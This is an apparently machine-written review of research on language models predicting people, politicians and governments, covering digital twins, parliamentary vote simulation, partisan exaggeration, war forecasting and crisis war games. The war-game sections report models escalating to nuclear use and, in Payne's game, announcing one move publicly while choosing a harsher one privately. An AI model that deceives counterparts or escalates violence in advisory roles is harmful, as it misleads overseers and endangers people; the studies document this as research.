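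Models can also overestimate how much people know. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) asked models what people in 125 countries believe about their compatriots' support. Giving the models the share of people in each country who were actually willing to contribute improved Claude's and Llama's predictions but, contrary to the researchers' expectations, made GPT's and Gemini's worse. GPT and Gemini relied too heavily on the real figure, as if people had an accurate idea of what their compatriots think.

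### Digital twins

Companies now sell "digital twins", models that are given a lot of information about a real person and answer questions on that person's behalf. In an early study with promising results, researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave the transcripts to a model and had it answer a long-running national survey. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* (2026) puts the model's accuracy at 85% of the participants' own consistency when they retook the survey two weeks later. For instance, if people repeated 80% of their answers, the twin would match 68%.

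Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested digital twins on a harder task. They started with people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, opinions, reasoning and finances. GPT-4.1 read each person's complete answers and then responded as that person in 19 new studies, which covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would apply for a job or share an article. The people themselves also took part in these studies.

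The researchers scored accuracy as one minus the average error, with error measured as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, answering 6 for someone who said 5 scores 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and those of their human counterparts.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
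| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy was about 75%, but random answers score 63%. The 500 answers improved accuracy by only 1.4 points over knowing nothing about the person, and the improvement over 14 basic facts was too small to distinguish from chance. They helped more with telling people apart, but the correlation was still weak at 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

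Correlation can improve without accuracy because it measures whether predictions track differences between people, not how close each prediction is to the person's answer. Say one person rates their lack of control over life at 2 and another at 4. A model given only their age and income might predict 3 for both. A twin might predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is still one point off, but the twin's predictions correctly show that the second person feels less in control.

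The twins' averages were not especially accurate either. They differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues calculate is about the error expected from asking ten people.

The twins' answers varied too little in 154 of the 164 outcomes, even though each twin had five hundred of a real person's answers to draw on. A twin's answers were closer to those the same model gave with no information about anyone than to those of the person it was imitating. In 2024, political scientists led by James Bisbee reported a similar problem when ChatGPT was given descriptions of Americans and asked to answer survey questions as those people. The averages were often close to the real ones, but the answers varied too little, and they changed with the wording of the prompt and with updates to the model. *Rationality Check!* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025)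 reports that groups of models are also more uniform and more cooperative than groups of people.

The twins' answers also leaned further toward what is socially acceptable than those of the people they were modeled on. They more often described people as fair and trustworthy, and they showed more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare and less use of Netflix and TikTok. The match was particularly weak on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable than the others. The answers seem to mix up two parts of social common sense, describing what people ought to do when the question is what they do. Post-training rewards considerate answers and may well be responsible, but Peng and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of the training text.

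Well-known experiments made the twins look better at predicting people than they were. People tend to keep whatever option a form has already selected for them. The twins showed this habit strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new test of the same habit, probably because they had learned the classic result from psychology papers. A company that checked its twins against textbook findings would wrongly conclude that they worked.

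Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro, a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the original answers, and Centaur. None clearly beat plain GPT-4.1, whose best correlation under any setting was 0.23. Centaur did worse, although it was trained on ten million human choices, perhaps because the surveys looked so different from the experiments those choices came from.

### Whose behaviour do models know best?

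The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views. Ashokkumar and colleagues found GPT-4's forecasts of experiments broadly accurate across groups, but Bickley notes some differences, with higher accuracy for white and Republican samples. These comparisons are between groups within the United States, where most of the evidence comes from.

Predictions are probably less accurate outside the United States. In 2023, Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared GPT's answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in dozens of countries. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70. That study is old for this field, and newer models have been trained on more text in more languages. But the study of climate opinions shows that good predictions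 for a country can still depend on the information researchers give the model about it, and there is little to give for a country without surveys.

Predictions are worse when the training text covers a narrow range of people. If a model has seen few accounts of how people in rural Gabon deal with a debt between cousins, then when prompted to play one of them, it may give a character with a Gabonese name the manners of a typical English-speaking internet user. A user who has never been to Gabon probably wouldn't notice.

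### Predicting a choice and explaining it

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Pirolli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that it leads away from such a theory, towards a model of behaviour without cognition. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) argues more generally that a model explains a choice only if it identifies what really produced it. People often confuse this with predicting the choice or writing a plausible reason for it.

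A model can predict a person's choice correctly and still give the wrong reason for it. Suppose it predicts that Priya will take a certain $40 over a gamble, and adds that she can't bear the thought of ending up with nothing. She does take the $40, but perhaps because she needed exactly that much for a taxi home. Both explanations predict the same choice, and the model could have written either one after settling on its answer. Telling them apart would require changing the situation, for example by offering her the same choice when she already has money for the taxi.

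Wang asks researchers who claim to have an explanation to meet four conditions. They should say exactly what they are explaining, such as a dislike of losses or a habit of looking only at the largest prize. They should rule out simpler systems that could pass the same test, including one that predicts the choice and then makes up a reason. Their evidence should fit the claim, so a claim about attention might need recordings of where people look. And they shouldn't extend the result to people or tasks they haven't tested.

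A model that matches people's overall choices for the wrong reasons can mispredict what they will do when conditions change. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) studied games in which players learn from the results of their own choices. The models' overall choices looked human, but they came from a stronger tendency than people have to follow the most recent result. After months of good meals, for example, a café might serve its customers a bad one. Two models that predict the same number of returning customers in an average week could predict very different numbers for the day after the bad meal.

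Wang doesn't deny that a model's suggestions can help to find explanations. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a system that uses them this way, called GeCCo, in which a language model writes theories of human choice as short computer programs. The programs predicted people's choices as well as or better than both Centaur and the best models that psychologists had written by hand. Anyone can read such a program, identify its assumptions about people, and design an experiment that could prove it wrong.

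### Correcting the model with real people

Developers can reduce some of these errors by training on human answers. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a fairly small open model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. On studies it hadn't seen, its predictions were 36% closer to the real distribution of answers than before the training. This method addresses the spread of answers as well as the average, but users still can't tell how far off the model is on their own question.

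A survey of a small number of real people can tell them. The method needs a model's predictions for a large group and real answers from a random sample of that group:

estimate = average real answer + λ × (average prediction for everyone − average prediction for the sample)

Suppose 100 shoppers rate a new price at 4.6 out of 7 on average. The model had predicted an average of 5.1 for these 100 and 5.2 for all 10,000 customers. With λ set to 1, the estimate for all customers is 4.6 + (5.2 − 5.1), or 4.7. The model's predictions are half a point too high, but this error cancels out because it affects both averages equally. The model contributes only the 0.1 difference between them, which suggests that customers in general would rate the price slightly higher than these 100 did. The same calculation works for the share of shoppers who would answer 1 or 7, so it can also correct predictions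 that are too narrowly spread.

How much this gains depends on how well the model tells individuals apart. If r is the correlation between predictions and real answers across people, and the model has made predictions for a very large group, the best choice of λ makes n real answers worth

n / (1 − r²)

With the twins' average correlation of 0.20, combining their predictions with data from 100 people gives about the same precision as data from 104 people alone. On the outcome about lack of control, where the correlation was 0.555, the equivalent would be about 145 people. Hewitt and colleagues' 0.85 doesn't belong in this formula because it measures how well GPT-4 ranks experiments, not people.

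A careless correction can make the estimate less precise than ignoring the model would. If the twins' answers vary half as much as people's and r is 0.20, setting λ to 1 makes the estimate about 5% noisier. This is why van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when several corrections of this type improve precision in experiments. They also provide software that helps researchers choose among the corrections and divide a budget between real participants and predictions. They consider simply replacing people with simulated answers unreliable.

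## Predicting and imitating politicians, partisans and governments

Researchers rarely have a sample of real decisions to check or correct a model's prediction about a political leader, because a leader may face a particular crisis only once in a career. A shop, by contrast, can check a forecast about its customers by asking 100 of them.

Politicians' intentions are also harder to infer than shoppers', because politicians choose their words for effect. A minister may threaten to resign because she wants to stay, and a government may threaten a war it hopes to avoid. The deciding events are often private, like the calls a minister makes to count her supporters before she resigns. Models are trained on plenty of text about a few famous leaders, but much of it comes from writers who already knew how events turned out. A model may therefore correctly report what Angela Merkel did in a crisis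 without being able to predict what another chancellor would do in the next one.

Votes in parliament are the most favourable case for prediction because members cast hundreds of them, the records are public, and most members belong to a party with well-known views.

### Forty-seven votes in the European Parliament

In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had language models play the members of that parliament. They collected 27,770 votes that 710 members cast on 47 important proposals in 2024. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 they used gave the best results. According to Meta, the model's training text ended before the first of these votes, so it shouldn't have included the results.

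Each persona prompt gave a member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group, which is an alliance of like-minded national parties that sit together. The prompt then presented the proposal through the speeches that the groups' representatives had made before the vote. The researchers shuffled the speeches and removed the names of politicians, parties and groups, so the model had to work out which arguments this member would accept. The model reasoned in writing, then voted for or against the proposal or abstained.

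Members voted in favour 77% of the time, so a program that always predicted "for" would usually be right without knowing anything about politics. Kreutner and colleagues therefore calculated an F1 score for each of the three options:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For votes against, precision is the share of the model's "against" predictions that were right, and recall is the share of actual votes against that it predicted. The overall score is the average of the three options' scores, weighted by how common each option was. Always predicting "for" scores about 0.87 on that option and zero on the others, so its overall score is about 0.67, compared with 0.79 for Llama.

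The table compares Llama with two simple rules. One of them, the "spokesperson" rule, uses a small classifier to judge whether the speech by a group's representative is positive, then predicts the same vote for everyone in the group.

| European group | Always "for" | Spokesperson | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left (far left) | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Greens | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
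| Renew (liberal) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| All members | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Llama scored highest for the centre-left and the liberals, but always predicting "for" did almost exactly as well for those groups. The persona made the most difference for the far right, although the score was still poor. Without a persona, Llama voted for 43 of the 47 proposals, so it may have done well on the centrist groups largely because they vote the way it does by default.

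The model correctly predicted a group's majority position in 86% of cases. It never predicted that most of a group would abstain, and it rarely predicted that individual members would. Abstaining is often tactical. A member whose national party and European group disagree can abstain to avoid defying either, but a model has no such incentive.

Kreutner and colleagues also had Llama rewrite the speeches to argue the opposite side. In a version without written reasoning, this lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.75. The simulated centrists mostly kept their votes, while simulated members of far-left and far-right parties changed theirs much more often. Hearing different speeches would probably not make real members of those parties change sides.

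### Would the party line do as well?

Most of the models' improvement came from knowing a member's party. A smaller Llama scored 0.68 when given only the member's name, 0.72 when also given the national party, and 0.73 when given everything else as well. A model that relies mostly on party should be compared with a rule that predicts everyone will follow the party line.

The spokesperson rule is a rough version of this, and Llama beat it without being told which group each speech came from. But a speech can be a misleading guide to how a group will vote. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025) reports a stronger version, in which models were given speeches by members of the European Parliament and asked how each speaker had voted. Half the votes in the test were for and half against, so guessing would score 50%.

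| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Follow the group's usual vote | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o, reading the member's speech | 84.2% |
| Follow the group's majority on that vote | 88.3% |

So the party line did better than the best model. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, because the rule uses the actual result of the vote, which nobody knows in advance. But someone who phoned the group's office the day before might often learn the line.

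GPT-4o's task was also easier than forecasting. A member who has just explained why she supports a bill will probably vote for it, so the model mainly had to understand her speech. When Yang and colleagues withheld the speeches and gave only the topic and the member's gender, GPT-4o scored 50.4%. Even with the speech, it missed some irony, and took one member's remark, "Of course, the Commission never makes mistakes," for support. It also tended to mistake complaints for opposition, as when a member called the implementation of a law disappointing and slow but voted for it.

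Research on the US Congress reports higher scores. *Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2024) simulated 432 members of the House of Representatives. Each member had a profile with personal details, facts about the district, bills the member had sponsored and 20 past votes. For each bill, the model considered what the member thought best, what the voters wanted and what the party leaders wanted. Simulated leaders voted first, and the others saw their votes before deciding.

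With GPT-4o mini, this system predicted 91% to 92% of votes correctly, compared with 79% without the profiles. The model doesn't seem to have relied much on memorized information about particular politicians. Accuracy fell by only about one percentage point when the researchers replaced names and bill numbers with random numbers, and by less than two when they swapped the names of members with opposing views.

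Li and colleagues compared their system with five earlier prediction methods, but not with the simple prediction that members of Congress vote with their party. In 2021 and 2022, members sided with their own party on 86% to 99% of the votes where most Democrats opposed most Republicans, depending on the party and chamber, according to figures from Brookings (2024), a Washington think tank. Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026) found that 2025 was the most partisan year in its records, with House Republicans again above 90%. On other bills most of both parties vote the same way, so predicting the party line works there too. A score of 92% is therefore about what one would expect from the party line alone, and possibly below it.

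The few members who break ranks matter most when a vote is close. Suppose the majority party has 220 seats and the minority 215, and three majority members rebel. The bill fails 217 to 218. The party-line rule predicts 432 of the 435 votes correctly, or 99.3%, but gets the outcome wrong. Neither the European studies nor the American one reports how often a model correctly identified the rebels.

Li and colleagues consider it an advantage that their system gives reasons for each vote. In one example, a simulated Republican supports a commemorative coin for the Marines because many of his constituents have served. But Kreutner and colleagues found that their models gave equally plausible reasons, with details from the politician's life, for votes the politician never cast.

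In *PoliticalSim*, Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026) argue that Li and colleagues oversimplified politics by leaving out committees, amendments and lobbying. Their own simulation includes these and uses 100 invented bills, which can't have been in any model's training text, but no real parliament has voted on them. The researchers also had to decide what the legislators want, and assumed that those elected by a district give 70% weight to the district and 30% to the party. The simulation is a reasonable way to explore how institutions work, but it can't show whether a model predicts real politicians.

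### More partisan than the partisans

Ordinary supporters of a party follow its line less closely than its legislators do. Many like one of its policies and dislike another, and most would rather talk about something other than politics. Language models asked to imitate these supporters tend to make them too political.

Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, studied 1,186 people who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election on X. The researchers had six models reply to the posts these people had replied to. In one version, they gave the model only the person's political leaning. In the other, they gave it the person's username, profile text and 30 of their posts.

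The posts made the models' replies much more partisan. When DeepSeek was told only that a person leaned Republican, about 45% of its replies supported the Republican side. When it also had the person's posts, 95% did. For people who rarely took sides, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%.

To measure this, Nudo and colleagues gave each reply a value s of 1 if it supported the Republicans, −1 if it supported the Democrats and 0 if it did neither. They gave each person a leaning C on the same scale and calculated:

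consistency = 1 − average of |C − s| / 2

If a Republican writes ten replies, six supporting the Republicans, three neutral and one supporting the Democrats, the average penalty is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 10, or 0.25, so the consistency is 0.75. A model that supports the Republicans in all ten replies scores a perfect 1, but it imitates this person less accurately. In the version with posts, most models were more consistent than the real people, and the larger Gemini model came closest to them.

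The models also overused each side's emojis and hashtags. About 13% of the real replies contained an emoji and 4% a hashtag, whereas these appeared in over 49% of Mistral's replies. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did, and some campaign hashtags 10 to 15 times as often. An automatic classifier labelled about 5% of the human replies as toxic. Google's models exceeded this rate when given a person's posts, and most models wrote replies that were more toxic than the typical post in their prompt. The distortion affected both sides but was greater for people on the right.

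More detail did help in one respect, by bringing the variety of the models' vocabulary closer to that of real users. Apart from the username and profile text, the extra detail consisted of posts about the election. Thirty posts about Trump and Harris give little indication of how often someone posts about other subjects, so a model could reasonably predict that she posts only about politics.

### Taking a persona apart

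In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) tested which parts of a persona cause the exaggeration. They built personas from real people's answers to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey that includes a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate parties and public figures from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Like earlier researchers, they turned ratings of 90 or more into statements such as "You love Democrats" and ratings of 10 or less into statements such as "You hate Donald Trump".

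The personas then rated the two parties themselves. The gap between their ratings of their own party and the other one was 15 points larger than in the survey. The researchers also put 500 personas on a simulated social network, where they could repost messages and follow each other. The researchers then repeated both tests after removing the love and hate statements, then the person's party, and finally the person's vote in 2020. Every version kept the person's general ideology and the issues they considered most important.

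| Removed from the persona | Gap in warmth between the parties | Following across party lines |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 points too large | almost none |
| Loves and hates | matches the survey | almost none |
| Party as well | too small | close to real networks for Republicans |
| 2020 vote as well | too small | close to real networks for Democrats too |

Michailidis and colleagues measured separation on the network with an index:

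E-I index = (links between parties − links within parties) / all links

In a Twitter network of US state legislators, 21.5% of links crossed party lines, which gives an index of 0.215 − 0.785, or −0.57. The full personas came close to −1, which means complete separation. The real networks in the comparison are made up of legislators and people who follow politicians, so ordinary users may well mix more.

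No version of the persona matched all the real figures. The second version looked best on warmth ratings alone, but its Democrats and Republicans still hardly ever followed each other. Removing the same statements only from the profiles that other users could see made little difference, so the separation came mainly from what each persona was told about itself.

The researchers suspect that a model treats every statement in a persona as an instruction. A person who rates the other party at 8 out of 100 may rarely think about it, but a model with "You hate Republicans" in its prompt processes that sentence every time it makes a decision. Adding "You love soccer" or "You hate soccer" didn't weaken the effect of the political statements. It did make soccer fans and soccer haters avoid each other somewhat, and more so once most of the political statements were gone.

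If removing a list of loves and hates from the prompt corrects the warmth ratings, the prompt's wording explains much of that error. That would weaken the idea that models exaggerate partisans because they learned about people from fiction. Nudo and colleagues instead attribute the exaggeration to pretraining, arguing that models give slogans extra weight because slogans help to predict the surrounding text. Neither group varied the training text, so the influence of novels, angry posts and later training is still unknown.

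### Life stories instead of labels

Other researchers have made simulated partisans more realistic by describing them to the model at much greater length. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the risk that a model playing a Republican will answer as Democrats imagine Republicans would, rather than as Republicans do. The two answers differ because partisans tend to overestimate how hostile the other side is and how ready it is to break democratic rules.

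The researchers had base models invent people by answering open-ended interview questions about their lives. Another model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones, such as when someone who lived in one state claimed to have always lived in another. It also rejected stray computer code and other nonsense. They collected about 40,000 of these life stories, averaging 2,500 tokens each, and matched them to real survey respondents by characteristics such as age, education and party.

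The invented people then answered survey questions about their own party, the other party, and what the other party thinks of them. Kang and colleagues compared the results with human answers using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. If half of the real respondents answer 2 and half answer 4, while every simulated one answers 3, the distance is 1. The life stories reduced the distance by up to 87% compared with earlier methods. Both the length and the consistency of the stories contributed to the reduction.

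This seems to contradict the finding that more detail makes partisans less realistic, possibly because the details were of different kinds. Nudo and colleagues added political posts, whereas an interview about someone's life covers their childhood, work and family as well as politics. The models also differed. Kang and colleagues used base models because they think post-training gives assistants a uniform voice, often liberal and cautious. Bisbee and colleagues had found that ChatGPT's simulated Americans varied too little and that its simulated partisans were further apart than real ones. Base models may partly avoid both errors.

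The 87% figure is the best case, and it is for survey answers. Nobody has yet put these invented people on Michailidis's social network to see whether they follow members of the other party. The invented people also represent groups, so a campaign can't use them to learn what a particular voter thinks.

### A war the models had not read about

Models' predictions about governments are harder to test than those about voters because there are far fewer governments, and the outcomes of most past crises are in the models' training data. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, cite research showing that telling a model to ignore an outcome it was trained on doesn't make it respond as if it had never seen that outcome. They therefore tested models on the conflict that began when the United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026, after the models' training had ended.

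They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March. At each one, five models received only news articles published before that moment, from outlets including Reuters, Al Jazeera and Fox News. The pool grew from 158 articles to 1,787, and the models got the most recent ones that fitted into the prompt. The models then gave probabilities in answer to 42 questions, which the researchers scored as follows:

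score = 1 − average of |p − y|

Here p is the probability the model gave, and y is 1 if the event had happened by the time the researchers finished, at least a week later, and 0 if it hadn't. A model that answered 50% every time would score 0.5.

| Subject | Example | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic shocks | Will gas prices rise after Qatar halts production? | 9 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of fighting | Will Iran retaliate militarily? | 13 | 0.74 |
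| Spread of the war | Will Britain become directly involved? | 13 | 0.67 |
| Political signals | Will Iran reduce its attacks after apologising to its neighbours? | 7 | 0.67 |

Li, Li and Zhou conclude that models trace the effects of an event better than they judge what governments intend. This is plausible, since closing a gas terminal has fairly predictable effects, while an apology may be sincere or a way to gain time. But the economic questions may have been easier. One was whether attacks on oil tankers could make oil prices volatile, which hardly anyone would doubt. No human forecasters answered the same questions, and a gap between nine questions and seven could easily be chance.

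The models' reasoning shows more clearly how they handled strategic speech. The day before the strikes, news outlets reported progress at talks in Geneva. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave these reports considerable weight and treated the United States' military build-up as possible leverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned that the build-up was so large that the United States couldn't back down without losing too much credibility. A few days later, opposition politicians in Britain were loudly demanding that the country join the war. Gemini treated this as a sign that Britain would join. Claude and GPT-5.4 gave more weight to the government's decision to stay out of the first strikes and to the lack of British warships in the Gulf.

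Claude was cautious about public statements, but it wasn't reliable throughout. When nine countries were involved and Israel had sent troops into Lebanon, all the models predicted that the war would probably spread further. Claude scored 0.35 on the questions from that moment, lower than if it had answered 50% every time.

The scoring method also rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a model that gives a probability of 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58, while one that gives 100% can expect 0.70. GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall score, 0.63, but that may be partly because it gave more cautious probabilities. Li, Li and Zhou acknowledge this problem and treat the scores as secondary to the reasoning.

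Using dated news kept the models from relying on hindsight, but hindsight still influenced which moments they were tested on. The researchers chose the 11 moments partly by asking five people in the region which events they remembered most vividly. A forecaster following the news in real time would also have had to consider the many alarming reports that came to nothing.

### Models against human forecasters

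Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by setting questions before anyone knows the answers. They usually score forecasts with the average of (p − y)², known as the Brier score, where lower is better. For the event with a 70% chance, the expected score is 0.21 for an honest forecast of 70% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%, so exaggerating no longer helps.

The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, which compares models' and people's forecasts on the same questions. When it started in 2024, expert forecasters were well ahead. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). Based on the trend, the institute projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Models have improved a great deal since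 that report, so the gap may already have closed.

ForecastBench covers politics along with economic data, the weather and other subjects, so its overall score doesn't measure how well models forecast political events. Politics may be harder for them if the pattern in the Middle East study holds. Political forecasts also need frequent revision, because situations can change overnight, as when a ceasefire collapses. Li, Li and Zhou cite a 2025 study, EvolveCast, which found that models changed their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when given new evidence.

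## Language models advising or playing states in a crisis

Suppose a neighbouring country's navy seizes a trawler. The deputy fisheries minister could ask a model to recommend a response for his own government or to predict what the neighbour's president will do next. Most war-game studies of language models measure something like the recommendation. Researchers describe a state and a crisis, have the model choose an action for that state, and record how aggressive the action is. If the model chooses a blockade, we learn something about the model, but not whether a real president would have ordered one.

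Only a comparison with people can provide evidence on that. Few studies include one, and the people in them have been experts or students playing a game, who wouldn't face the consequences of a war they started. Researchers could at least check models' forecasts about the 2026 war with Iran against what happened, which they can't do with an invented war.

### Eight invented nations and a crisis near Taiwan

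Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, set up a game of 14 simulated days between eight invented nations, with a single model playing all eight. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, which ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action by its severity:

score = 2ˣ − 4

Here x runs from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for a nuclear strike, so the scores run from −2 to 60, and it takes thirty de-escalating actions to offset one nuclear strike. All five models in the study escalated at the start, even in games where no nation had attacked another, and scores sometimes rose by more than 50% in a single day. Nuclear strikes made up about 7% of the one base model's actions, but at most about 0.2% of the four assistants' actions.

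*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and language models responded to the same simulated crisis. The 214 experts, in 48 teams, played American officials advising the president about a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated similar teams. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, matched the experts most closely. It chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as they did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. In the team discussions the models wrote, hardly anyone disagreed, which the researchers called "farcical harmony".

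They then told the models that every member of a team was a "strict pacifist", or that every member was an "aggressive sociopath". No model's choices differed significantly between the two kinds of team. Real pacifists and real sociopaths would surely have given the president different advice, so the models were apparently giving their own answer whoever they were meant to represent, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict a particular leader. Models simulating partisans made the opposite error and made them too extreme. The descriptions of the players may have had little influence here because the military briefing was long. All three models are several generations old, and a newer one might well do better.

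### Superpowers played by models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two rival nuclear superpowers, loosely based on those of the Cold War, through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn had three steps:

1. The model assessed the situation, including its opponent's intentions and credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
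3. It announced a move in public and chose one in private, and the two could differ.

Both sides moved at the same time. The program occasionally replaced a move with a more violent one, and only the side whose move was changed knew this was an accident.

In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting their forces on alert. Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, were also used in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases an accident turned an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. Models that were losing sometimes fought less fiercely, but no model ever made a concession, although eight of the available moves were concessions, ranging from a minimal gesture to complete surrender.

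Payne argues that the models had a rich theory of mind, and the games contain some striking examples. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At the middle levels of escalation, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time, and its opponents failed to adapt. In another game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns against Gemini. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often didn't do what it said, and predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 would be "fearing my 95% nuclear superiority". The prediction was wrong, and GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign.

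Some of this reasoning is weaker evidence than it seems, because the game's prompts elicited it. Every turn began with a request to assess the opponent, so a model trained on a lot of writing about strategy would naturally discuss credibility and resolve. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so when Gemini played that leader and wrote that its unpredictability was a deliberate tool, it was partly repeating the instructions.

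The predictions are better evidence, since they could be wrong. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's move by an average of 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000, and Gemini's by 149. A model could achieve some of this accuracy by assuming that the opponent will keep acting as before. That assumption would also explain the worst mistakes, which came when a deadline approached and GPT-5.2 abandoned its earlier restraint. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline against the other two models but won 75% of those with one.

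### The same choices as students?

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students at American universities who had taken part in four exercises written by their instructors. The exercises covered the Middle East; the United States, China and Taiwan; the Arctic; and a wildfire. In each round, a group chose one economic, one security and one political action for the country or organisation it represented. The models got the same reading material and chose from the same lists of actions. The table shows how often each model chose the same action as the students.

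| Model | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Mistral 3 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The menus had three to six options, so a model choosing at random would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time. Four of the six models clearly beat that in the first round, but in the second all six did only about as well as random choice.

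The fall in agreement is probably less dramatic than it looks. Agreement was highest in the wildfire exercise, which had only one round, so the second-round figures leave out the easiest case. The published prompt also asked for both rounds in a single answer, so a model had to plan its second moves without knowing the results of the first round, which the students had discussed before choosing again. A student in the same position might have disagreed with the class just as often.

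The models' explanations for their choices were mostly about stability, coordination and avoiding risk. Solopova and colleagues conclude that models reason about world politics cooperatively and rarely adversarially. They used GPT-4o to sort the models' explanations into categories. The largest category, with over a third of the main reasons, covers both avoiding escalation and deterring an enemy, so a threat justified as deterrence would be grouped with a call for talks. The analysis didn't include the students' reasons, so we can't tell whether the models sounded more cooperative than people do.

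Models' explanations of their actions are also a poor guide to how violent those actions are. In Payne's game, GPT-5.2 described the nuclear campaign it launched against Gemini as "controlled" and "strictly limited".

### How the rules shape the result

Versions of GPT-5.2 fought nuclear wars in Payne's games but recommended summits and phone calls in Solopova's exercises. The rules explain much of the difference. Solopova's exercises required a political action in every round, so even the most hawkish player had to choose from a list of mainly diplomatic moves. Payne's games had a winner, and most ended when one side completely defeated the other. The instructions for one scenario added that this opportunity might not come again.

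In Payne's games, the models also reacted to each other. If one side escalates because it expects the other to, both can end up escalating much further than either would have recommended if asked a single question. A student exercise of one or two rounds leaves little time for this to happen.

The way of counting matters too. Payne reports the share of games in which something happened at least once, and an average game had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent chance p of a nuclear strike, the share of games with at least one would be:

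1 − (1 − p)³¹

If p is 2%, that is 47% of games, and if p is 10%, it is 96%. Real decisions in a crisis aren't independent, since one strike tends to provoke another, but the calculation shows how a model that rarely chooses a nuclear weapon on any one turn can still use one in most of its games. A low rate per answer and a high rate per game may therefore describe the same behaviour.

### A hundred and fifty-one nuclear dilemmas

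Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) counted single answers instead. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, they put 151 scenarios to eight models. About half the scenarios concern escalation in a crisis. The others concern arms control, stopping another state from getting nuclear weapons, and deciding whether to build them. The researchers varied the countries in each scenario and added or left out sentences about the danger, which gave them 9,514 prompts. They asked every model each prompt five times and got about 380,000 answers.

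In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of those answers recommended threats. Recommendations to use nuclear force made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude made none.

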